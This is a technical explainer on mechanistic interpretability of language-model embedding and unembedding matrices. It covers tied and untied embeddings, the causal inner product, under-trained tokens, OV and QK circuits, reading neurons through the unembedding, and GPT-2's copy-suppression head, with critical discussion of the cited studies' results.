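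Unlike the adjustment on the output side, subtracting the mean column from W_E would change what the first layer receives. It can still help when comparing columns with each other, since trained embeddings often have a large component in common. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) centers the columns before measuring cosines, and cites earlier work that linked the common component to token frequency rather than meaning. In its comparison of six models, the tendency of embeddings to share a direction was about 60 times stronger in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next-highest model, so uncentered cosines between that model's input embeddings would mostly measure the common component.

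### Tied and untied embeddings

In a model with tied embeddings, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so a token's input column and output row are the same vector. Researchers introduced tying in 2017 for recurrent networks, where it improved predictions and saved memory. The savings are large in small models. In Pythia-70M, which doesn't tie, the two matrices hold about 73% of all parameters, compared with about 9% in Pythia-2.8B.

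Small models therefore tend to tie the two matrices, while large ones tend not to. According to Shravan, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 have tied embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 do not. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models tie them, and those from 8B upward don't. But size is not a reliable guide. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, as tied. A newer open-weight model's configuration file usually has an entry showing whether the matrices are tied.

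Tying makes the two stored matrices equal, but the final gain still applies only on the output side. After folding, a token's output row is its embedding with each coordinate multiplied by the corresponding entry of the gain, so the two vectors can point in noticeably different directions.

A tied matrix has to represent tokens both as inputs and as predictions. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied matrices with those of similar untied models to find out which role shapes a tied matrix more. They compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, a tied one from February 2024 and an untied one from July 2024. They also compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which is untied and was trained on the same dataset.

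Separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a map from one matrix to the other, either a rotation or an unrestricted linear map. They then calculated the cosine between each token's two vectors and averaged the results over the vocabulary.

| Models | Matrices compared | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
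| OLMo-1B | Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo-1B | Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Untied output and tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Untied input and tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Untied input and untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both comparisons, the tied matrix is more similar to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. Fitting a linear map can make even unrelated vectors look alike. For random matrices of OLMo-1B's size, with about 50,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, it would give an average cosine of about 0.2. The values after fitting, 0.719 and 0.525, are both well above that baseline.

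Lopardo and colleagues also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbors were the same in two matrices. This works for models of different widths, so they could compare Qwen3-4B, which is tied, with Qwen3-8B. The tied matrix shared 71% of its neighbors with Qwen3-8B's output matrix and 37% with Qwen3-8B's input matrix. For OLMo, the figures were 73% and 50%. The difference was smaller for GPT-Neo, whose tied matrix shared 41% of its neighbors with Pythia's output matrix and 37% with Pythia's input matrix. Pythia's input and output matrices shared 61% with each other.

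The table's near-zero similarities between different models before fitting are expected, since the models' coordinates are unrelated. But the input and output matrices of a single model use the same residual stream, so the cosine of 0.012 for the untied OLMo model means that a token's input vector is on average almost perpendicular to the output vector that scores it. W_U therefore does not undo W_E in this model either.

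#### Why the output role dominates

Training changes the output matrix faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the output rows of the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.56 with their initial values, compared with 0.87 for the input columns. Each training step adjusts every output row, because the model gives every token a probability, but it adjusts only the input columns of tokens in the current text. The difference can shrink later. By the end of Pythia-1B's training, the average cosine was 0.21 for the output rows and 0.32 for the input columns.

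Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B from scratch with tied embedding and unembedding matrices and recorded where the gradients came from. The output side contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm in the first 1,000 steps.

They then multiplied the input-side gradients by five in another training run. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from single runs, which makes them weaker evidence of a causal link than the paper suggests. The intervention also did not consistently improve benchmark performance.

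The last experiment tested whether the output bias makes a tied matrix worse as an input. It used a tuned lens, a trained map from a layer's hidden states to the model's final prediction, and measured how far the lens's output was from that prediction. At the input layer, the tied model in each pair had the larger error, even though its hidden states there start from the same vectors that score the output. The error was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied one, about 17 for GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 for Pythia (untied), and about 25 for the tied Qwen3 model and 12 for the untied one.

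Some of these values seem too high to measure only what the hidden states contain. If the error is calculated in the usual direction, giving every token in Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 the same probability would produce an error of at most about 17 bits, so an error of 25 bits suggests that the trained map had not converged. Lopardo and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers may make up for the early difference. An earlier study of multilingual models found that tying the embeddings lowered the average benchmark score only slightly, from 62.7 to 62.3.

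#### Which matrix to use

W_U, after folding and centering, is the right matrix for finding which tokens a vector makes more likely as predictions, while W_E is the right one for finding what an early component receives when a particular token appears in the text. In an untied model, using one in place of the other can give an unrelated answer.

In a tied model, multiplying a first-layer neuron's input weights by W_E still shows exactly what the current token contributes to that neuron's input, apart from the division by σ. The matrix's bias toward its output role matters when comparing tokens, because two columns that are close together are more likely to reflect how the model predicts the two tokens than how it processes them as input.

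### Dot product or cosine

Rotating the residual stream changes neither dot products nor cosines, so both are valid measures. But they can rank tokens differently, because the dot product scales with the length of a token's row, while the cosine depends only on its direction.

In the toy model, the centered row for "sat" is (1.67, 1.67), with length 2.36, and the row for "dog" is (−0.33, −1.33), with length 1.37. For the vector (1, −0.6), the dot products are 0.67 for "sat" and 0.47 for "dog", and the cosines are 0.24 and 0.29. The vector therefore raises the logit of "sat" more, although it is closer in direction to "dog".

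The dot product is better for questions about predictions because the model computes logits this way. When a vector points at the same acute angle to two tokens' rows, the token with the longer row gets the larger logit. The cosine is better for questions about resemblance, such as which tokens have similar embeddings.

Tokens with similar embeddings don't necessarily have similar meanings. Shravan searched the input matrices of six models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, for the nearest neighbors of common words. The neighbors were mostly other spellings of the same word. In DeepSeek-V3, the neighbors of "run" were versions with a capital letter, a leading space or a period, and did not include "running", "runner" or "ran". The pattern appeared in both tied and untied models. A list of ten nearest neighbors may therefore contain only one or two distinct words.

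### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question whether ordinary angles between output rows have any meaning. Let λ be the final hidden state after normalization. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace every row w by Aw and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ (A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse), and the logits stay the same:

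(Aw)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀλ) = wᵀλ

But the dot product of two rows generally changes. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles over another.

This is consistent with the result that normalization permits only rotations, because Park, Choe and Veitch change the vector after the final normalization, where only W_U acts on it. An ordinary transformer would need an extra matrix at that point to make the change, so its architecture fixes the angles in the residual stream. The angles are therefore well defined, but they may not correspond to relations of meaning.

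The proposed alternative starts from pairs of tokens that differ in one respect. For the concept male→female, these include "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". The average difference between their output rows gives a direction for the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English→French and English→Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that gives zero for every pair of separable concepts.

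Testing every pair of concepts would be impractical, so the paper adds an assumption: in a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are uncorrelated. Whether a random token is French, for example, shows little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v

where Cov(w) is the d × d covariance matrix of the output rows. The conditions still leave d numbers undetermined, and the authors choose the simplest values because they have no principle for preferring others. So this is one causal inner product out of many.

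To calculate it, one centers W_U, multiplies each row by Cov(w)^(−1/2), and takes ordinary dot products of the results. Statisticians call the first two steps whitening, because the transformed rows vary equally in all directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same procedure to measure how independent pairs of concepts are.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7B version of Llama 2. They estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its token pairs, then compared it with the difference between the two tokens in the remaining pair. For every concept except thing→part, that difference lined up with the direction much better than differences between random tokens did. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as the different verb forms, had larger inner products.

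Finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence on its own. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The toy model shows how whitening can contribute to this. Before whitening, its centered rows have a cosine of 0.47 for "cat" and "dog" and −0.86 for "cat" and "sat". Afterward, every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so "cat" is no more similar to "dog" than to "sat". Whitening always makes the cosines equal when there is exactly one more token than dimensions. Llama 2 has about eight tokens per dimension, so the effect is less extreme, but random directions in its 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

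The paper also changes the model's output by adding Cov(w)⁻¹ times a concept's direction to the final hidden state. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male→female vector made "queen" the most likely next token and pushed "king" out of the top five. The relative probability of "king" and "King" did not change, but because only W_U comes after this state, that result repeats the orthogonality test in another form. In another test, on French and Spanish text from Wikipedia, the French→Spanish direction separated the two languages. This test used the ordinary dot product between a hidden state and an output direction, so it supports the direction rather than the new inner product.

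The ordinary dot product gives the logits, so no other inner product is needed to find the tokens that a hidden state promotes. The causal inner product is an option for comparing two output directions, or for turning an output direction into a change to the final hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch do not claim that it applies in earlier layers.

### Token frequency and under-trained tokens

A token's frequency in training affects the length of its vectors. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied model's input matrix, most lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial values. In the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most common tokens. At that stage of training, a ranking by dot product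 would favor moderately common tokens.

The rarest tokens cause more trouble. Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo call these under-trained tokens. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse the GPT-2 tokenizer.

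For the output row w of a token with predicted probability p, the gradient of the loss at one position is

(p − y) n(h)

where n(h) is the normalized hidden state and y is 1 if the token comes next and 0 otherwise. If the token never comes next, y is always 0, and gradient descent keeps moving its row away from the hidden states. All such rows receive similar updates, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. An input column changes only when its token appears in the text. Otherwise it stays at its initial value, or shrinks toward zero if the training uses weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero at each step.

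Both effects can produce false matches. In normal use, the shared direction gives under-trained tokens very low logits. But a researcher may interpret a vector by itself, such as a neuron's output vector or the difference between two hidden states. If that vector points away from the typical hidden state, many under-trained tokens can rise to the top of the list.

In W_E, the problem comes from dividing by length. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a fourth token whose input column had shrunk to (0.01, −0.006). Its cosine with the vector (1, −0.6) would be exactly 1, the best possible match, although the dot product is only 0.014. Centering causes a different error. Subtracting the mean column from a column near zero leaves roughly the negative of the mean, so all the shrunken tokens appear almost identical.

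Land and Bartolo developed a way to find these tokens from the weights:

1. Choose some entries that the model can't have learned, such as unused placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text.
2. Average their output rows, and rank all tokens by the cosine between their rows and this average. If the model is untied, rank them by the length of their input columns instead.
3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. Count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

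In OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, both rankings closely followed how often each token appeared in it. Checking the top 2% confirmed 175 under-trained tokens, and checking the entire vocabulary found only 16 more. Across the models that Land and Bartolo tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The number of confirmed tokens ranged from 6 in Jamba v0.1 to 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

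The length test depends on how the model was trained. An early version of OLMo used no weight decay, so its unused columns did not shrink and only the output-side test worked. A token may also be well trained in only one of the two matrices. A marker that opens every text appears constantly as an input but never as a prediction, so a match with it can be genuine in W_E but false in W_U.

Under-trained tokens also affect the causal inner product, because its covariance matrix counts every vocabulary entry equally. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) keeps this uniform sampling when it restates the formula. In Qwen1.5 32B, 1.6% of the tokens are confirmed as under-trained, and these tokens would contribute far more to the covariance than they do to actual text.

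A simpler precaution is to restrict the list of candidates. Murphy and Brostow started from the 40,000 most frequent English words and kept only lower-case dictionary words that had more than three letters and were single tokens in all five of their tokenizers. This left 13,369 words. A filter like this removes most false matches, but it also hides the correct reading if the vector stands for a punctuation mark, a piece of code or a word in another language.

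## Reading the weights as relations between tokens

The embedding and unembedding matrices can relate the weights of any component that reads from or writes to the residual stream to tokens. Multiplying the weights that read from the stream by W_E gives one entry per input token, and multiplying the weights that write to it by W_U gives one entry per predicted token. This uses only the weights and doesn't require running the model.

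| Weights | Product | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector k of a neuron | W_Eᵀ k | What a token's embedding adds to the neuron's input |
| Output vector v of a neuron | W_U v | What the neuron adds to a token's logit per unit of activation |
| W_OV of a head | W_U W_OV W_E | What attending to one token adds to the logit of another |
| W_QK of a head | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | The attention score between two tokens |

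The entries have exactly these meanings only if the component receives plain embeddings and its output reaches W_U unchanged. Apart from normalization, a model with one attention layer and no MLPs meets both conditions.

### Multiplying out a one-layer model

In such a model, the hidden states that reach the attention heads are columns of W_E. Substituting them into the formula for a head's output and multiplying by W_U gives the logits at position i:

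zᵢ = W_U W_E xᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) xⱼ

The first term is the direct path, which supplies bigram statistics. Each of the others leads through one head, from a token xⱼ in the text to the logits. The same substitution gives the attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of xᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) xⱼ

In their 2021 framework for transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues call W_U W_OV W_E a head's OV circuit and W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E its QK circuit. Both are V × V tables in which each column is a source token, the token the head attends to. In the QK table, each row is a destination token, where the head's output arrives. In the OV table, each row is a possible next token whose logit changes.

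We can study the two tables separately. If we fix the attention weights at their values from one run, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. The tables leave out position, which these models add just before computing queries and keys. A few heads depended mainly on position, including one that attended to the current or previous token, and a table of token pairs explains little about such heads.

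To illustrate these tables, we can add a head to the three-token toy model, with W_OV and W_QK both equal to −I, the matrix that reverses every vector. The table below lists each source token's attention score when the destination is "sat", and what that token adds to the logits if it gets all the attention.

| Source | Score from "sat" | Added to "cat" | Added to "dog" | Added to "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
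| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| sat | −2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

For the text "cat sat", the scores at "sat" are 1 for "cat" and −2 for "sat" itself. Softmax turns them into attention weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, so the head adds about (0.9, 0, −1.7) to the logits. This raises the probability of "cat" after "sat" from 0.50 to 0.72 and lowers that of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.28.

This head copies, because every token in the table raises its own logit more than any other. Judged by W_OV alone, the head seems to delete information, because it writes the negative of what it reads. But each token's output row in the toy model points away from its input column, so writing the negative raises that token's logit.

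### Skip-trigrams and the "keep … in bay" error

A QK entry and an OV entry with the same source describe a pattern of three tokens: a source, a later destination, and the token that follows the destination. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, since other text may come between the source and the destination.

In the trained models examined, many of the largest table entries involved copying, sometimes in ways that depend on the tokenizer. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space may be a single token, while "Ralph" without one splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other entries reflect facts. "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

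The tables also explain an odd kind of error. Suppose one head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its contribution to a skip-trigram is a product of two numbers:

(attention from destination to source) × (OV entry for source and next token)

Neither number depends on both the destination and the next token. Suppose the attention weight on "keep" is 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and the OV column for "keep" adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both logits at either destination, so it raises the wrong combinations "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the correct "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Changing the attention weight at a destination scales both contributions there by the same factor. For a fixed source, the table of the head's contributions by destination and next token has rank 1, but a table that raised only the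 two correct combinations would have rank 2.

Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their models' weights. Other terms can make up for them. A second head raises the possible rank to 2, and the direct path can lower the logit of "bay" after every "in". A full table of three-way combinations would need V³ entries, and Elhage and colleagues think the factored form probably helps the model overall despite the errors.

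Single entries in the QK and OV matrices are easy to misread. Softmax compares only scores with the same destination, so adding a constant to a whole QK row doesn't change the attention weights, and scores in different rows are not comparable. An OV entry near zero doesn't show that the model ignores a relation, because another head may attend to the same token and produce the effect.

### Handling billions of entries

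With 50,000 tokens, one OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, and every head has a QK table of the same size. Fortunately, nobody has to write them out. W_OV is the product of an output matrix W_O with, say, 64 columns and a value matrix W_V with 64 rows, so

W_U W_OV W_E = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)

The two factors on the right contain 6.4 million numbers in total. A researcher can store the factors and compute a single row or column of their product when needed.

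Some summaries of the large table can be computed without building it. For any two matrices A and B, the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the nonzero eigenvalues of W_U W_O W_V W_E can be computed from W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64. The same reordering works for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, but not for matrix norms. Elhage and colleagues published a correction after their software applied a similar shortcut to a norm. The error affected one diagram, and the corrected version showed more interaction between the heads of a two-layer model.

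### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales: Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. In an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. If v also has entries of both signs, it describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words, and attending to one group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

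The toy head's table has eigenvalues 5, 1 and 0. The eigenvector for 5 is (1, 1, −4), which contrasts the two animals with the verb. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, −1, 0), which contrasts "cat" with "dog". The eigenvalues add up to 6, as do the diagonal entries 1, 1 and 4. These two sums are equal for every square matrix, so the sum of the eigenvalues measures how much tokens raise their own logits overall.

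In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many are complex. But many trained heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider a table for two tokens:

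| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Added to A | 6 | 4 |
| Added to B | −3 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 3. But attending to B raises A and lowers B, so this head favors A whichever token it attends to. This can happen because the eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Here they are (1, −1) and (4, −3), which point in almost the same direction.

Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, but not as proof. A stricter test is to count the tokens whose own logit is the one they raise most, or among the few they raise most. That test would miss looser forms of copying. For example, in somewhat larger models they observed heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

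### Reading MLP neurons as promoted tokens

About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its MLPs. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so we can't multiply W_E through an MLP to W_U, but we can read the neuron's input and output vectors separately. For a neuron in the last layer with output vector v, W_U v gives its exact effect on the logits, apart from the final normalization. In earlier layers, W_U v gives only the direct effect, because later components also use the neuron's output.

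Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether such lists make sense at every depth. A neuron with activation m adds mv to the stream. If u is a token's row of W_U, this multiplies the token's probability, before softmax divides by the total, by

exp(m uᵀv)

The input determines m, but the ranking of the tokens by uᵀv is fixed in the weights. Because the softmax total also changes, a token gains probability only if its factor is larger than the average factor, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A positive score therefore doesn't always make a token more likely, although Geva and colleagues interpret it that way.

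Graduate students in natural language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten neurons per layer, sampled from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They described any pattern shared by at least four of a neuron's tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" near the top of its list. For comparison, the students also saw lists from random vectors and from the combined output of whole MLP layers.

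| Source of the list | Tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Tokens that fit a pattern, Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron output vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in noise. The share of top tokens that fit a pattern was more than twice as high for real neurons, but almost two thirds of GPT-2's top tokens still fit none. Geva and colleagues believe the annotators missed some patterns because many tokens are word fragments or rare words. Counting patterns of function words and punctuation would raise the whole-layer figures to 46% and 39.4%. An MLP's output is a sum over many neurons, so a meaning that is clear for one neuron can be lost in the sum.

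An intervention gives better evidence that the lists reflect what the neurons do. Geva and colleagues increased the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons, chosen for the tokens they promote, and the toxicity of the generated text fell by almost 50%.

They also examined how a leading candidate loses the top rank, this time in a 24-layer GPT-2. When an MLP layer moved the model's eventual prediction to the top, the ten most influential neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3. When a layer pushed the top candidate down, the ten most influential neurons gave that candidate an average score of 0.1. Candidates thus seem to drop mostly because neurons promote other tokens rather than suppress the candidate.

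*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that many current models use gated MLPs such as SwiGLU, which have an additional matrix of input weights. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as positive. When it is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list, so readers have to check both ends.

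### Extending the method to all weights

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed a way to read every weight matrix in a deep model as tokens. They worked mainly with GPT-2, where W_U is the transpose of W_E. Their argument starts with a change of variables. Instead of a hidden state h, take its V token scores, ĥ = W_Eᵀ h. To recover h, they use a right inverse of W_E, meaning a V × d matrix E′ with W_E E′ = I:

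h = E′ᵀ ĥ

We can substitute h = E′ᵀ ĥ wherever a weight matrix reads the stream. A neuron's input kᵀh becomes (E′k)ᵀ ĥ, so E′k holds one weight per token. An attention score becomes ĥᵢᵀ (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) ĥⱼ, and a head's output, expressed in tokens, becomes (W_Eᵀ W_OV E′ᵀ) ĥ. If we ignore normalization and bias terms, this rewriting is exact at any depth.

But W_E has many right inverses, because V is larger than d. The usual choice is the pseudo-inverse, W_Eᵀ (W_E W_Eᵀ)⁻¹. Dar and colleagues instead set E′ to W_Eᵀ, which isn't a right inverse. Their formulas then become the products in this section's first table, with W_Eᵀ in place of W_U.

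The toy model shows the difference. Take W_E from the toy model, and let a neuron have the input vector k = (1, 0).

| | cat | dog | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose, W_Eᵀ k | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The first row lists what the neuron receives from each token's embedding. The second row lists weights for the token scores of a hidden state. For the hidden state (0, 1), those scores are 0, 1 and −1. Weighting them by the second row and adding the results gives 0, the neuron's true input, while using the first row as the weights gives 1.

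Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because people read only the top of a list. They drew random pairs of vectors, expressed both as tokens, kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens of each, and checked how well the product of the shortened lists matched the original dot product. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. But the pseudo-inverse does better with long enough lists, and in GPT-2 large it did better at most list lengths, though its scores fluctuated wildly. So the exact derivation doesn't justify the lists that people read. A simpler justification for the transpose is that it lists the tokens whose embeddings have the largest dot products with a weight vector.

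#### Tests on GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads. Dar and colleagues selected some by hand and published the 50 largest entries of each head's OV table. One head in layer 21 connects fragments with full names, such as "Hug" with " Hughes". Another in layer 19 connects initial letters with word endings, such as " G" with "vernment". So some heads in the upper layers have readable tables, but we can't tell how many from a hand-picked selection.

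One study compared the top 100 tokens of each neuron's input vector with those of its output vector. Vectors from the same neuron shared more tokens than randomly paired vectors did, which suggests that neurons often promote tokens related to the ones that activate them. But only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of at least 15%.

They also ran 60 movie reviews through the model and checked how many of a hidden state's top tokens appeared in the token lists of that layer's most active weight vectors. The overlap was higher than for randomly chosen hidden states. This links the lists to the model's behavior, but overlap can't show that a listed token caused that behavior.

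Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the top three layers of GPT-2 base to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, then translated the changes in the weights into tokens. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the changes to the query, key, value and neuron input weights, but not in the changes to the neuron output vectors or W_O. Their absence is surprising because the neuron output vectors and W_O write to the residual stream, which makes them the weights with the best justification for being read through W_U.

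The method also doesn't work directly on the value vectors that W_V produces inside each head, because their 64 or so coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the queries and keys. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested this on 100 factual prompts in GPT-2 medium. When they padded a head's 64 numbers with zeros and read them directly through W_U, the resulting tokens were unrelated to the model's output. When they first multiplied the numbers by W_O, the top tokens overlapped with those of the attention layer's output, mostly for the few heads with the largest outputs.

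#### Comparing and combining models

Rotations of the residual stream cancel in token products, so these products can also be used to compare separately trained models that share a vocabulary. Dar and colleagues took pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds, expressed their weights in terms of tokens, and matched the layers whose weights correlated most. Each layer generally matched the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the conversion to tokens, the matches looked random.

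They then tried to join two models without any training, which they call stitching. They took hidden states from GPT-2 medium, converted them to token scores with that model's W_E, and converted the scores into GPT-2 base's coordinates with the pseudo-inverse of its own W_E. They fed the result into the three fine-tuned layers that classify movie reviews. With hidden states from GPT-2 medium's top layers, three of 11 random seeds gave about 70% accuracy on the IMDB reviews. The others stayed near 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Token scores can therefore carry useful information from one model to another, but eight failures in 11 attempts make this weak evidence for a space common to all transformers.

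Researchers still use the approach, and Zhang and colleagues include vocabulary projection among six families of methods for locating the parts of a model that matter for a behavior. But the tests described so far used GPT-2, BERT or similarly small models, and newer architectures change some of the matrix products. Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The attention score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so a head has a different QK table for each distance.

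### What heads in later layers receive

The biggest problem with reading deep models this way is that only the first layer receives raw embeddings. A head in a later layer receives the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, but its OV and QK tables, calculated with W_E, describe its response to the embedding alone. Chang and Bergen found that a single layer of GPT-2 large turns the hidden state far from the direction of its embedding.

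If the earlier layers contain only attention heads, one can still expand the attention score into a sum of terms. In each term of a second-layer score in a two-layer model, the query and the key each come either directly from their own token or through a first-layer head. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is the term where both come directly from their own tokens. For induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, the important term is the one that forms the key from the preceding token. MLPs prevent a full expansion of this kind because they are nonlinear.

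Part of what the first layer adds depends only on the current token, though, and one can calculate that part in advance. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, pass each embedding through GPT-2 small's first MLP, with attention switched off so that no other token can affect the result:

eₜ = MLP₀(W_E xₜ)

The paper calls this the effective embedding. The vectors eₜ for all tokens form a d × V matrix, which can replace W_E in the tables.

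In GPT-2 small, the replacement works well. McDougall and colleagues subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP, leaving that MLP's output in place. On 3,000 web documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model hardly needs the columns of W_E after the first layer. A likely reason is that GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. The columns also have to score predictions, as Lopardo and colleagues found for other tied models, so the first MLP may have to turn them into a more useful input.

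#### A copying score for names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already used a similar correction. They studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone. GPT-2 small usually completes them with the other name, "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they call name movers, seemed to copy "Mary" into the prediction. To check whether these heads copy names in general, they calculated a score for each head:

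1. Run the model on a sentence and take the hidden state at a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV, as if the head attended only to that name.
3. Apply the final normalization and W_U, and check whether the name is among the top five tokens.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 samples and report the share that pass.

All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Two other heads lowered the logit of the correct name. With the sign of W_OV reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The hidden states come from real sentences, so they include whatever the first attention layer added, which the effective embedding does not. The score measures what a head would write if it attended to a name, but not whether it attends to one.

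#### A head that suppresses copying

One of the two heads with reversed signs is head 7 in layer 10, or 10.7. McDougall and colleagues used token tables to work out what it does on ordinary text. For its output, they calculated

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the entry for each token's effect on itself should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, it was among the ten most negative. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "the" and "in". The table also predicted the head's behavior on real text fairly well. In 78.2% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

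The attention side needed a different matrix for each position. By layer 10, the hidden state at the destination already contains a good deal about the coming prediction. McDougall and colleagues therefore used rows of W_U for the query and effective embeddings for the key:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

For 95.7% of tokens, the largest entry in the row was the one whose source and predicted tokens were the same. When the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers its logit, which makes the correct word "war" more likely.

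Because W_U and W_E are tied in GPT-2, a head that looked for earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar table. To rule this out, the researchers used effective embeddings on the query side as well. The match was much weaker, so the head responds to the predicted token rather than the current one.

To isolate this mechanism, they then kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next, and from each of these only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with average values. The remaining mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, measured by how far the model's predictions moved.

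That figure depends on the measure. The mechanism accounted for only 45% when the measure was the absolute change in loss at each token. The figure should also be compared with the scores of other heads. Several in the last three layers scored above 50% on the original measure in at least part of the same procedure, though most of them don't suppress copying. Head 10.7 still had the highest score of all the heads tested.

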